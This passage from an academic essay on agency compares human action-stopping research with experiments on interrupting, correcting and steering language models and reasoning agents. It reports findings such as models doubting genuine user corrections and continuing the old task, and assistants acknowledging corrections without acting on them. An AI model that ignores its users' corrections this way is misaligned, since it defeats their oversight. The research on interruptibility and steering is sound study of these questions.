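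*Discovering Agents* (2022), which looks for agents in diagrams of cause and effect, uses one variable for the agent's decision and another for the result, which may be overridden and is not itself a decision of the agent's. Most people would likewise say that when the harness archives a file instead of deleting it, the agent tried to delete the file and did not do the archiving.

### Outputs that look like evidence

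Systems that learn by predicting what someone else would do have a different problem. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* that these systems make mistakes if they treat their own outputs as evidence about the world.

In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. When the expert opens box 1, the model can correctly infer that the prize is there. Now suppose the model has to choose with no information about where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, it will infer that the prize is certainly in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have inferred with the same certainty that the prize was there.

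To avoid the error, the model has to treat its own choice as an intervention, meaning something set from outside the usual chain of causes. Let θ be the prize's location and a the chosen box. For the expert's choice, P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1, because the location caused the choice. For the model's own choice, the correct probability is P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = 1/2, where "do" marks an intervention. The model can learn about the prize's location from the effects of its choice, such as seeing the frog, but not from the choice itself.

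Ortega and colleagues also simulate a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If a model that has learned from this expert tries arm 3 and wins nothing, its estimate that arm 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If it also counts its own choice as evidence of which arm is best, the estimate rises to 33%, because the expert is six times as likely to pick an arm if it is the best one, and this outweighs the loss. In three simulated runs of 20 rounds, a model making this error settled on the wrong arm twice, while a model that treated its choices as interventions settled mainly on the best arm in all three.

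A language model's text mixes tokens from the user with tokens from the model, and the architecture does not distinguish them. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says the menu has cheeseburgers. The customer corrects it, saying the menu has tacos, but when the customer asks again, the chatbot repeats its mistake because it treats its own earlier statement as evidence about the menu. The error is small when the rest of the text makes the facts clear, and it disappears if the expert whose text the model learned to predict had no information that the model lacks. Their analysis concerns models that learn by prediction. Current agents also learn from the results of their own outputs, which probably reduces the error, though Ortega and colleagues do not estimate by how much.

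One possible remedy is to let the model choose during training and then have the expert say what they would have done. Recordings of experts are not enough, because once the model chooses differently, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Brains may solve a similar problem by sending a copy of each motor command to the sensory system, which is one explanation for why people cannot tickle themselves.

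This is the only one of these lines of work in which a system has a practical need to know which outputs are its own. An output counts as the system's own here if the system produced it, whether or not it could have stopped. Text that a user inserts into the model's turn is therefore an observation, even if it looks like the model's writing. Whether models can tell the two apart is an empirical question. The same distinction applies to interruptions. If the programmer halts the agent, the halt is evidence that the programmer may have seen a problem, whereas the agent learns nothing from halting itself beyond what it had already read in the test output.

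However, this notion of ownership is too broad to define action. A random slip in sampling is also an output that the system produced and should not treat as evidence. The result shows why an agent needs to track where its outputs came from, but not that every output is something the agent did.

### Where the agent ends

Each of these models starts with a boundary between agent and environment. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no boundary is uniquely correct, and that whether a system is an agent at all depends on a frame of reference the observer chooses. They start from four conditions for agency: the system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a prior choice.

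The boundary between an agent and its environment can be drawn in different places. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, where the stick could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Nan Jiang's example is a learning program with a neural network. The agent could include every layer and the random number generator, or only the last few layers, in which case the earlier layers belong to the environment and supply the agent with observations. Jiang proved that moving the boundary can change important quantities, including which policy is best.

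Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes. Goals are also hard to identify, since a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees behaves exactly as if that were its goal. Whether a system adapts depends on how adaptation is defined. A fixed policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the policy itself must change.

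Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to future work. The argument about boundaries is weaker than the others, as they partly acknowledge. Someone who draws the boundary around the person and someone who includes the stick may be discussing different systems, and they need not disagree about either. The fact that several frames are possible also doesn't make them equally good. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose the frame that best predicts or explains behaviour, and if that principle is sound, the choice is not arbitrary.

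The most useful boundary for an agent may depend on what is being predicted. Someone predicting which commands will reach the company's server should include the harness, because its filters and time limits affect which commands get through. Someone predicting how the same model would behave in another company's product should leave it out. Excluding the harness is easy in agents with the split design that *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes.

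Researchers can therefore use a formal model to derive consequences once they have specified where the agent ends and which events are its actions. They can prove, for example, that interrupting a task at the right moment is beneficial, or that a certain learning rule is unaffected by a supervisor's corrections. These proofs cannot show that the specification is right, because they assume it. If a programmer and a toolmaker disagree about whether the harness's time limit was part of the agent that ran the tests, each can write a consistent model. They will have to settle the disagreement with evidence about how the system works and reasons for caring about one boundary over the other.

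## Experiments on how people stop their own actions

Levy's account requires the ability to stop a movement while it is under way, and Frankfurt's requires readiness to intervene. Psychologists have measured how quickly people can stop and found that they lose this ability shortly before a movement ends.

### The race between going and stopping

In the stop-signal task, a person presses the left key when an arrow on a screen points left and the right key when it points right. On about a quarter of trials, a cross replaces the arrow a fraction of a second later to signal that the person should not press. A successful stop can't be timed directly because no press occurs. Logan and Cowan (1984), in *On the ability to inhibit thought and action*, offered a way to infer how long stopping takes. In their theory, the arrow starts a "go" process, the cross starts a "stop" process, and the person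 presses only if the go process finishes first. A person who notices their own mistake can also start the stop process without an outside signal. The theory covers thoughts as well as movements.

Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019), in *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*, explain the calculation. Suppose someone completes 200 ordinary trials and fails to stop on 45% of the trials with a cross. The stop process beats slow presses and loses to quick ones, so the presses that escape should be the quickest 45%. The stop process therefore finishes at about the time of the 90th-quickest ordinary press. If that press came 480 milliseconds after the arrow, and the cross appeared 260 milliseconds after the arrow on average, then

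stopping time = 480 − 260 = 220 milliseconds.

The estimate is most reliable when people fail to stop about half the time. The computer therefore shows the cross slightly later after each success and slightly earlier after each failure, often in steps of 50 milliseconds. Experimenters also tell people not to wait for the cross, since waiting distorts the estimate.

The calculation assumes that the go process runs the same way whether or not a cross appears. If so, presses made despite the cross should be quicker on average than ordinary ones, and Verbruggen and colleagues advise against estimating a stopping time for anyone who shows the opposite pattern. Another error arises when a person misses the cross because their attention lapses. The stop process never starts, but the calculation counts it as having started and finished too late, which makes the person seem slower at stopping than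 they are.

The model also fits experiments on speech, hand grip and whole-arm reaching, according to *Failing to attend versus failing to stop*. In *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping*, Jana, Hannah and colleagues (2020) traced what happens in the body between the signal to stop and the stop. Activity over the right frontal part of the brain rose about 120 milliseconds after the signal. The whole motor system became less excitable at 140 milliseconds, muscle activity fell at 160, and the stopping time estimated from behaviour was about 220. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. One theory is that the brain first pauses all movement and then cancels the particular command, but *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping* reports that the general suppression can end a movement by itself.

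A quick key press can take less than 220 milliseconds, so once the finger starts to move, it is too late to react to a cross and stop the press. Such presses raise the same problem for Levy's account as the dart throw.

It is harder to say whether a press counts as an action when a cross appears and the person tries to stop but presses anyway. It may not count under Kelley's definition, because the person no longer aims to press when they do. But if the race model is right, the press comes from the same go process as an ordinary press, and the person started that process intentionally. It therefore seems better to call it an action that the person tried to stop too late.

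### Libet's veto

In 1983 the physiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked and to note when they first felt the urge. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes spontaneous movements. It began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people reported feeling the urge only about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain begins such movements before the person is aware of wanting to make them.

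Reimer (2022), in *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?*, describes how Libet then looked for another role for the conscious will. Some participants had reported suppressing urges. In a later experiment, Libet told people to prepare to move at an agreed time and then hold back, and they could stop themselves in the last 100 to 200 milliseconds before that time. Libet proposed that people can consciously veto what their brains have unconsciously begun.

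Libet thought the veto saved free will only if no unconscious process had caused it. Max Velmans objected that a veto could begin unconsciously and still be the person's own free choice. Libet replied that the person would then be aware of the choice but not control it. Reimer compares Libet's view to a driver inside the body who can only brake. Velmans's argument is stronger, because every decision has some cause in the brain, and if having such a cause made a decision someone else's, nobody would ever decide anything.

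Libet's experiment also had a practical weakness, because people who know from the start that they will hold back may never fully intend to move. To test whether someone can cancel a real intention, an experimenter has to surprise them after they have begun to prepare.

### A duel with a computer

Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) did this in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* by connecting the stop signal to the participant's brain activity. *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment* (Schultze-Kraft, 2016) gives the full design. The team recruited twelve people but dropped two whose readiness potentials were too weak for the computer to detect. The other ten each sat with a foot near a pedal and watched a light. Starting two seconds after the light turned green, they could press the pedal whenever they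 liked, unless the light turned red. They won points for pressing on green and lost points for pressing after red.

In the first stage, the light turned red at random times. The team used recordings from this stage to train a program to recognise the readiness potential, and in the next two stages the program turned the light red whenever it detected one. Before the last stage, the experimenters told participants that the computer was set up to predict their movements and asked them to be unpredictable. Electrodes on the calf showed when the muscle became active, which marked the start of the movement.

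| Outcome | Random red lights | Program in control, participants not told | Program in control, participants told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed with no red light | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed despite the red light | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Began to move but did not press | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Red light and no movement | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

People hardly ever moved if the light turned red more than 200 milliseconds before the muscle would have become active. The team called this deadline the point of no return. If the light turned red later, people began to move but could often stop before the pedal went down. A movement took about 316 milliseconds from the first muscle activity to the press, so there was a second deadline partway through the movement for stopping the press. The readiness potential starts a second or more before the movement, so people can still stop the movement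 after the potential begins.

The trials with a red light and no movement are ambiguous, because the person may have cancelled a movement or never prepared one. The team therefore looked for another sign of preparation, a weakening of certain brain rhythms that has a different source from the readiness potential. A second program trained to recognise this sign was 58.9% accurate on the ambiguous trials and 50.5% accurate when the red light was random. Guessing would score 50%. So people probably cancelled a movement in some of the ambiguous trials, but the difference is too small to tell how many.

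Telling participants about the program did not help them escape it, and their readiness potentials kept the same shape. In a later experiment, *Suppress Me if You Can*, people received feedback on their readiness potentials and still could not suppress them, although longer training might have helped. People can therefore cancel a movement without being able to control the brain activity that precedes it.

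### What the 200 milliseconds measure

Schultze-Kraft takes the results to show that movements have a final ballistic stage in the brain, which can't be stopped once it begins, contrary to earlier stop-signal research. That conclusion goes further than the data. Schultze-Kraft also attributes the 200 milliseconds to the time people need to see a red light and respond to it. In the experiments by Jana and colleagues, about 160 milliseconds passed between the signal and the drop in muscle activity. That would leave only about 40 milliseconds for any ballistic stage, and the difference between the two tasks might account for those. If a stop signal could reach the motor system faster, the point of no return would probably move closer to the movement.

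The point after which people can no longer cancel a movement also varies. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* reports a gradual transition between red lights that came in time for people to abort a press and those that came too late. Other researchers have estimated the point by playing tones at random times and asking people to cancel any movement they were about to make. *Probing for Intentions* reports that Matsuhashi and Hallett put it at about 130 milliseconds before movement, but cautions that the tones may themselves disturb the intention. In *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act*, a similar task with twelve people gave an average of 252 milliseconds, with individual results from 80 to 670. The median was close to 200, which agrees well with the result of the duel. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* describes the limit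 by force instead of time. People could halt a movement they had partly begun as long as the force on a sensor had not fallen below a certain level.

Reimer reports that Lüder Deecke and Surjo Soekadar doubt the duel tested self-initiated movement, because the coloured lights and the set time window influenced when people decided to move. Aaron Schurger and colleagues argue that the early part of the readiness potential reflects random fluctuations in brain activity, which trigger a movement only when they happen to cross a threshold. If so, some people who "cancelled" after the readiness potential began had not yet decided to move. They could still have stopped the movement, but calling that a veto would be misleading. According to *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, the readiness potential may be absent before more deliberate choices, so the duel's result may not extend beyond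 arbitrary movements like pressing a pedal.

Reimer's own objection is that the researchers write as if participants intervened in their own brain processes, like someone removing a domino from a falling row. Reimer argues that the go and stop processes interfere with each other, while the person only changes their intention from pressing to holding still. Someone about to drop a banana peel into a bin also changes their intention when they see that the bin has no bag. In contrast, someone who holds their nose to stifle a sneeze does act on their own body.

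This distinction seems right, and it shows that the phrase "the power to stop" is ambiguous. A person can stop a movement by no longer intending it, or by restraining the moving body part. Only the first way requires the movement to have come from the person's intention.

### Anarchic hand syndrome

People with anarchic hand syndrome, a neurological disorder, cannot control what one of their hands does. *From My Arm Rising to Me Raising It* (Rigato, 2019) describes how the hand may undo a shirt while the patient tries to button it with the other hand, or slap the patient's face. Its movements look goal-directed, and nearby objects often trigger them. Patients accept that the hand is part of their body, unlike people with what Rigato calls alien hand syndrome, but they deny that its movements are their doing. They express frustration and sometimes hold the hand back with the other one.

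The unbuttoning is plainly not the patient's own act, even when the good hand is strong enough to prevent it. The patient restrains the other hand as they might restrain another person's, and only the restraining is their act. So being able to stop something is not enough to make it one's own act.

A defender of Levy's view could answer that what matters is the power to stop a movement directly, by changing one's intention. Rigato says that patients cannot inhibit the hand's movements in this way, so on this narrower claim the unbuttoning is not their act, and the syndrome fits Levy's account rather well. But tics are still a problem for the narrower claim. Some people with Tourette's syndrome feel an urge before a tic and can hold the tic back with effort, yet Rigato classes these tics as behaviour that falls short of action, because they come from an inner drive and not an intention. Rigato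 puts kleptomania in the same class, which is harder to accept, since a kleptomaniac who waits until the shop assistant turns away seems to be acting.

Whether patients accept a movement as their own does not settle whether it is an action either. People with utilisation behaviour, which can follow damage to the frontal lobes, use whatever objects they see, even putting a second pair of glasses on over the first. They do not find this strange and say they had to do it, but patients who recover are baffled by what they did. They accept the movements as their own at the time, whereas patients with an anarchic hand reject the hand's movements. Rigato counts neither kind of movement as action.

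A better test might be how the movement came about. Shepherd (2015), in *Conscious Control over Action*, describes experiments in which people pressed a button that produced a tone. Their brains responded less strongly to the tone than usual when they pressed voluntarily, but not when magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex made the finger press. Shepherd takes this as evidence that a person's intentions affect how the brain processes feedback from a movement. The difference depends on what caused the press, and the experimenters could detect it without asking anyone to stop.

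### Timing a coding agent's stops

Researchers could run a similar test on a coding agent by having it start a command, sending it a reason to stop after varying delays, and recording how often it cancels in time. Suppose a script deletes a table 20 seconds after it starts. A warning takes up to eight seconds to reach the model, because the harness must first give the model a turn, and the model needs another four to write the request to cancel. The delay can total 12 seconds, of which the model accounts for only four, so a warning sent more than eight seconds after the script starts may come too late. The test would therefore measure the model and harness together, and a faster harness would improve the result without any change in the model.

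Engineers would not need the race model to find these times, since the logs record when the warning arrived and when the command ended. The race model's assumptions also fit only some of an agent's processes. They fit a command on a server, which runs independently while the agent decides whether to cancel it. But when the agent is writing out its reasoning, the same forward passes that continue the text also process the warning and produce the decision to stop, so there is no separate stop process to time. Researchers could instead count how many tokens the language model writes after the warning appears. The experiments on interrupting models, described next, measure related abilities.

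It is also unclear which kind of control the test would detect. *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, which discusses brain implants that turn neural signals into continuous speech, distinguishes veto control, the ability to halt the speech, from control over the process that produces it. For someone who stops their arm just before touching a hot stove, the two may be the same. With an implant, they diverge as the device contributes more to the speech. A coding agent that cancels a command has only veto control over what the server is doing, much like the patient who grips the anarchic hand. Its stopping time would be the same for a backup job that a colleague had started.

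## Experiments on whether models can stop and steer their own processing

A language model can stop reasoning after any token, either on its own or because a user halts it, whereas a person can't stop a quick key press once it has begun. Researchers are therefore more interested in why models stop than in how fast they can. In some experiments they interrupt a model and record what it does next, and in others they look for signs that it interrupts or steers itself.

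A model that stops or changes course may simply be responding to its input, since any new words in its text change which words are likely to follow. It may instead have learned a habit of writing "wait" or ending its reasoning at the kinds of points where training rewarded this, whether or not stopping helps now. Or it may be guided by an aim, in Frankfurt's sense that it is ready to correct the process if it strays. Everything a language model does depends on its input and training, so evidence for guidance has to show more than that dependence. The model should stop at different points when its task is different, and it should get back on course after many kinds of disturbance.

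### Cutting a model's reasoning short

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer. They first let a model solve each problem without interruption, then cut its trace off at a point between 10% and 90% of the way through, inserted a message, and let the model continue. The problems ranged from school arithmetic to programming tasks and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. The three main models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. The experiment needed models with public weights because the companies that sell closed models do not let customers edit a model's reasoning partway.

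In the harshest condition, the researchers closed the reasoning section so that the model had to answer. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of reasoning the model had already done, so unfinished reasoning usually helped. But on hard problems, the models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its normal length. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. In programming tasks, the extra reasoning went into code comments, which the computer ignores. One model wrote in its comments that it was stuck, then tried another approach.

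A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes reasoned after answering. In one problem, Chris is 4, Ben is two times older than Chris, and Caroline is three times older than Ben. When the researchers forced an answer, the model said Caroline was 12, then worked through the problem and got 24. Wu and colleagues suggest that training to reason step by step takes precedence even when the answer is already there, which would make the extra reasoning a habit. But the model could also have been correcting a rushed answer, as a system aiming to get the age right would. Either way, closing the section marked as reasoning did not stop the reasoning, so a user who wants to stop it has to halt the output altogether.

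In a milder condition, the researchers asked the model to hurry but let it go on reasoning. This did little harm on easy problems but reduced accuracy by up to 30% on hard ones. The drop came largely from what Wu and colleagues call panic, in which the model ends its reasoning after using less than 1% of the space it has left. GPT-OSS-20B panicked in 30.5% of AIME runs when told to hurry 30% of the way through its trace, but in only 4.6% when told at 90%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often. Qwen3-8B panicked in 13.1% of runs when the researchers had asked it from the start to keep its reasoning brief, and in 3.8% when they had not.

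In one case, the problem was to find the chance that a lottery player had won the grand prize, given that she had won some prize. Before the interruption, GPT-OSS had worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and that one of them wins the grand prize, so the correct answer was 1 in 115. After the message, the model ended its reasoning at once, wrote out the same numbers, and gave the chance as 1 in 105, an error that a brief check would have caught.

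Panic might look like obedience to a new aim, since stopping at once does satisfy a request for a quick answer. This is hard to judge because, in the main experiments, the researchers wrote the message in the model's own voice, including the words "I will complete my reasoning promptly". A model that stops after this sentence may be obeying a user, or it may be continuing a passage whose narrator has just said that the reasoning is nearly over. The second possibility requires only sensitivity to input, not an aim. A person who is good at hurrying also decides which steps to skip, and the panicking models showed little sign of doing so.

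An outside system can sometimes choose a better moment to stop a model's reasoning than the model does. *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes a controller that checks a model's intermediate answers and cancels the rest of the reasoning once the controller accepts one. On 768 questions, this reduced the average time from 7.5 seconds to 5.0, while the number of correct answers fell from 654 to 652. The controller accepted a wrong answer 25 times, but in 23 of these cases the model's final answer would also have been wrong.

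All 369 traces that the controller cancelled matched the uninterrupted traces token for token up to the point of cancellation. Whether or not the model's reasoning was its own, the controller's ability to interrupt that reasoning did not change it, much as Jones kills Smith for the same reasons whether or not Black is watching.

### Changing the task midway

Wu and colleagues also let models start on an altered version of a problem, then inserted a correction partway through that restored the original. In the altered version of one programming task, a jury awards each band a score from 0 to *y*, and the correction changes the lowest score to 1. Accuracy fell by up to 60%, and it fell most when the correction came late. Without the correction, the models almost never gave the original answers, so they had not simply memorised them.

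About 80% of the errors came from what the researchers call self-doubt, in which the model noticed the correction, questioned whether it was genuine, and kept solving the old problem. When the researchers added a short statement to the inserted text, in the model's voice, that it had verified the update, the loss disappeared on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and shrank on AIME. Giving the correction in an ordinary user message worked slightly less well than this, but better than inserting the correction into the model's reasoning without the added statement.

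The self-doubt was partly reasonable. The instructions had warned the models to expect updates, but the researchers put the correction inside the model's reasoning, where users do not normally write. The remedy was a false statement, since the model had verified nothing. It could still restore accuracy, which suggests that the models were able to solve the corrected problem but had difficulty deciding whose words to follow.

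Agents that act on websites face a harder version of the problem, because they cannot undo everything they did before the correction. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 165 tasks involving an online shop, a forum, a map, a coding site and a site for managing shop content. About 60% of the way through each task, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. The agent then had to continue from the page it had reached, with its earlier actions still in effect.

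When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within ten further actions and 55% within thirty. The weakest model, Mistral Large 3, completed about 23% within thirty. For each model, only one to five of the 165 tasks failed because of the interruption itself. Agents that never received the user's corrections almost always failed the corrected tasks, so the agents that succeeded must have used the corrections. This comparison does not show how much harm it did to receive the information late, since some of the failed tasks might have been too hard for the agent anyway.

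Adding a requirement changed the average number of actions by less than one in either direction, although most models wrote more text. The agents were therefore not generally starting over. This fits guidance fairly well, because someone who guides a task keeps what is still useful and changes the rest. But an agent that forgot its old plan and made a new one from the current page would behave in much the same way, so the number of actions is not enough to tell the two apart.

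A model can also notice an interruption without acting on it. *EchoChain* (2026) studies voice assistants that can listen while they speak. In one example, a user interrupts to say they need to limit caffeine, and the assistant acknowledges this but then recommends a caffeinated drink. *EchoChain* calls this failure "contextual inertia" and uses "interruption amnesia" for cases where the assistant takes in the new request but loses an earlier one. An assistant may learn to acknowledge corrections without learning to act on them, so a model's statement that it is changing course is poor evidence that it has done so.

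### How a model learns to stop and turn back

An uninterrupted reasoning model ends its reasoning the same way it ends its turn, by making a closing token likely. Similarly, it backtracks by making a word such as "wait" likely. Once that word is in the text, a change of approach becomes likely too.

Training sets these probabilities. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek first trained its R1 model to imitate a large collection of reasoning traces, some of which human annotators had corrected. It then used reinforcement learning, with fixed rules for scoring answers in mathematics, code and logic. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did before a well-scored answer, including where it stopped or turned back. Unlike the metareasoning programs described earlier, a model could therefore learn to stop at sensible points without estimating the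 value of further thought.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the internal cause of turning back, or backtracking. A model's activations are the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token. Researchers can average these numbers over two sets of tokens and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction. Adding the direction to the activations while the model is writing, a method called steering, often makes the model behave as it did in the first set. For backtracking, the direction was

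*v* = (average activation shortly before backtracking) − (average activation at comparable points overall).

The team studied a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1. They measured backtracking mainly by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". The direction had the strongest effect when they computed it from tokens 8 to 13 places before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. So the model's activations already differed before the word "wait" appeared.

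Ward and colleagues also had the original Llama model, which does not backtrack, read the same traces, and computed the direction from its activations. More surprisingly, this direction made the reasoning model backtrack about as effectively as the one computed from its own activations. Neither direction made the original Llama backtrack. The original model evidently already represented something useful, and the reasoning training connected it to backtracking.

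The direction has no strong link to the word "wait" in the part of the model that turns activations into tokens, so it does not simply make that word more likely. Other directions, including ones computed from sentences that made a deduction or set up the problem, had much less effect. But random noise somewhat increased the number of "wait"s, while the text apparently remained coherent.

These results best fit a learned habit, since the researchers could make the model backtrack without giving it an error to correct. But they do not establish how backtracking works when nobody interferes. Similarly, magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex can make a person's finger press a button, but this does not show that ordinary button presses lack an aim. If the direction represents something like doubt about the previous step, the habit would also serve the aim of getting the right answer, but Ward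 and colleagues do not know what it represents. They studied only one reasoning model. The direction was often active when the model did not backtrack and sometimes absent when it did, so it can be only part of the cause.

### Correcting course under disturbance

A better test for guidance is to push a model off course and see whether it recovers. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this to nine reasoning models. They chose mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve, cut each model's reasoning trace at one of five points, and changed it in one of seven ways. Some changes were harmless, such as a paraphrase. Others replaced a step with a random paragraph from Wikipedia, or added a faulty step or an invented mathematical fact. Each model then continued from its own altered trace eight times.

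In most conditions, the models still reached the correct answer in at least five of eight attempts on nearly all of the problems. Larger models recovered better, and early changes did more damage than late ones. Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions sometimes more than tripled the length of the trace. Phrases of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check", often followed the insertion and seemed to help.

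The models recovered from many different disturbances, as guidance predicts. A habit of doubting odd text would not be enough to solve the problem afterwards. But the paraphrases count against a pure guidance explanation. When only the style of the reasoning changed and its content stayed the same, the models expressed less doubt and made more mistakes. Style should not matter if an aim alone determined when a model checked its work. Most plausibly, the checking serves the aim of solving the problem, but the model's own way of writing helps to trigger it.

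This ability to disregard inserted text may be related to the self-doubt that Wu, Miroyan and their colleagues found. In both experiments, the model encounters words in its own reasoning that do not fit what came before. It should reject an invented fact but accept a user's correction, so a model that mostly rejects such words will do well on one test and badly on the other.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models 38 ordinary questions while steering their activations towards an unrelated topic at every token, so the disturbance did not go away. They adjusted the steering strength so that first attempts at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance on average. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was explaining how to calculate a probability while being steered towards human body positions. It began writing about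 standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The new answer scored 75, despite an irrelevant reference to a law of optics.

Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 answers, so the restarts were a response to the steering. The measure counts only restarts that the model put into words, so it would miss cases where a model returned to the question without saying so.

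The model might have detected the disturbance in its activations, or it might have noticed that its own text was off topic. To find out which, McKenzie and colleagues gave the drifting text to the same model with the steering switched off. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about half with steering. So reading the text was enough to cause a restart, and steering made restarts rarer and less successful.

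The restart could still be more than mere sensitivity to input. The coding agent that cancelled its tests also noticed its error by reading text, as do people who reread an email and delete a careless sentence. This depends on whether the model's response varies with the task. A model guided by an aim should restart if a paragraph about sitting and standing appears in an answer about probability, where it is off topic, but not if it appears in an answer about posture.

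McKenzie and colleagues took 38 good answers and paired each with the wrong question. They then searched for internal features that responded differently to the matched and mismatched pairs, and found 26. Since the answers were the same in both sets, these features had to reflect how an answer fitted its question. Switching them off reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, whereas switching off other features of similar activity did not reduce successful restarts. This is modest evidence that the fit between answer and question helps cause the restarts. The researchers are cautious because about half of the features were more active for matched pairs, and some seemed to concern the structure of a text more than its relevance.

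They also asked whether the text of the correction was enough to keep the model on topic after a restart. For 447 successful recoveries, they compared the relevance of three kinds of text written under the same steering. Text with nothing relevant before it scored 8.7. Text that followed a relevant passage, which was the same length as the model's own correction but written without steering, scored 30.4. The model's actual correction scored 54.5. Having relevant text to continue therefore accounts for about half of the improvement, and the researchers leave the rest unexplained. Part of the rest may be due to selection, because they chose these 447 episodes for the model's good second attempt but did not choose the comparison texts this way.

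Two further results show that a model can easily be made to restart more often without getting better at correcting itself. Adding an instruction to stop and return to the topic after any drift increased the share of Llama-3.3-70B's answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%, but still only about half of the restarts helped. Training a smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but each one was no more likely to succeed. The instruction may have given the model a new aim or just made phrases like "wait" more likely.

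By Frankfurt's standard, Llama-3.3-70B had at best a weak and unreliable readiness to compensate. The reasoning models that von Recum, Girrbach and Akata tested did much better, but they were trained in long reasoning, and each disturbance happened only once. It is unclear how well they would do against steering that continued for the whole reasoning trace.

### Thinking about aquariums while writing something else

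The experiments so far concern what a model writes. An ordinary model cannot stop its own forward pass, but an aim might still influence what happens within one. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this on nine versions of Anthropic's Claude. Lindsey instructed the model to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In the comparison condition, the model was told not to think about the word.

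To measure the effect, Lindsey estimated how the model represents aquariums by taking its activations when it was about to talk about them and subtracting its activations for other material. Lindsey then calculated the cosine similarity between this pattern and the activations on each token of the copied sentence. Cosine similarity is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Patterns for other random words provided a baseline.

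All nine models represented the word above the baseline when told to think about it. When told not to, they represented it less strongly, but most still did so above the baseline, much as people find it hard not to think of something someone has just mentioned. In Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the experiment, the representation faded to the baseline by the last layer, where the model determines its next token, while in older models such as Claude 3 it was still present there. Opus 4.1 could therefore represent the word without moving towards writing it.

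The word "aquariums" appears in the instructions in both conditions, so its presence alone cannot explain the difference. Perhaps positive phrases produce a stronger representation than negative ones. Lindsey tested this possibility with several other wordings.

| Wording given to Claude Opus 4.1 | Difference between positive and negative versions |
|---|---|
| Instruction to think, or not to think, about the word | Clear |
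| Promise of a reward, or threat of a punishment, if the model thinks about the word | Similar |
| Statement that the thing does, or does not, exist | Weak or absent |
| Statement that the user often, or seldom, thinks about the word | Weak or absent |
| Promise or threat that applies if the user thinks about the word | Weak or absent |

The last row is the most informative because its text mentions the word, a reward and the act of thinking, but has the user do the thinking. The effect depended on whether the text gave the model a reason to think about the word, which simple sensitivity to words would not predict. A learned habit is also a less likely explanation here than for backtracking, because developers have no obvious reason to train a model to keep a word in mind without writing it. The ability may instead be a by-product of training the model to write about whatever the user requests.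 Lindsey suggests that the model probably uses similar mechanisms to think about a word and to write about it.

Guidance requires more than this. The representation rose sharply on some tokens and fell on others in no obvious pattern, and nobody tested whether the model would restore it after a disturbance. Researchers could test this by repeating Lindsey's experiment and using steering to weaken the representation partway through the sentence. If the representation returned to its earlier strength only when the model had been told to think about aquariums, that would be good evidence that an aim was guiding it.

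On Wayne Wu's account, a person controls some features of an act while others are automatic. If an instruction can serve as an intention, then the model in Lindsey's experiment controls one feature of its processing when it thinks about aquariums while copying a sentence, though the exact tokens on which the representation of aquariums strengthens are automatic. The forward pass would still not be an action of its own, but an agent's aims would affect it from within as well as from outside.

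### Neurofeedback for language models

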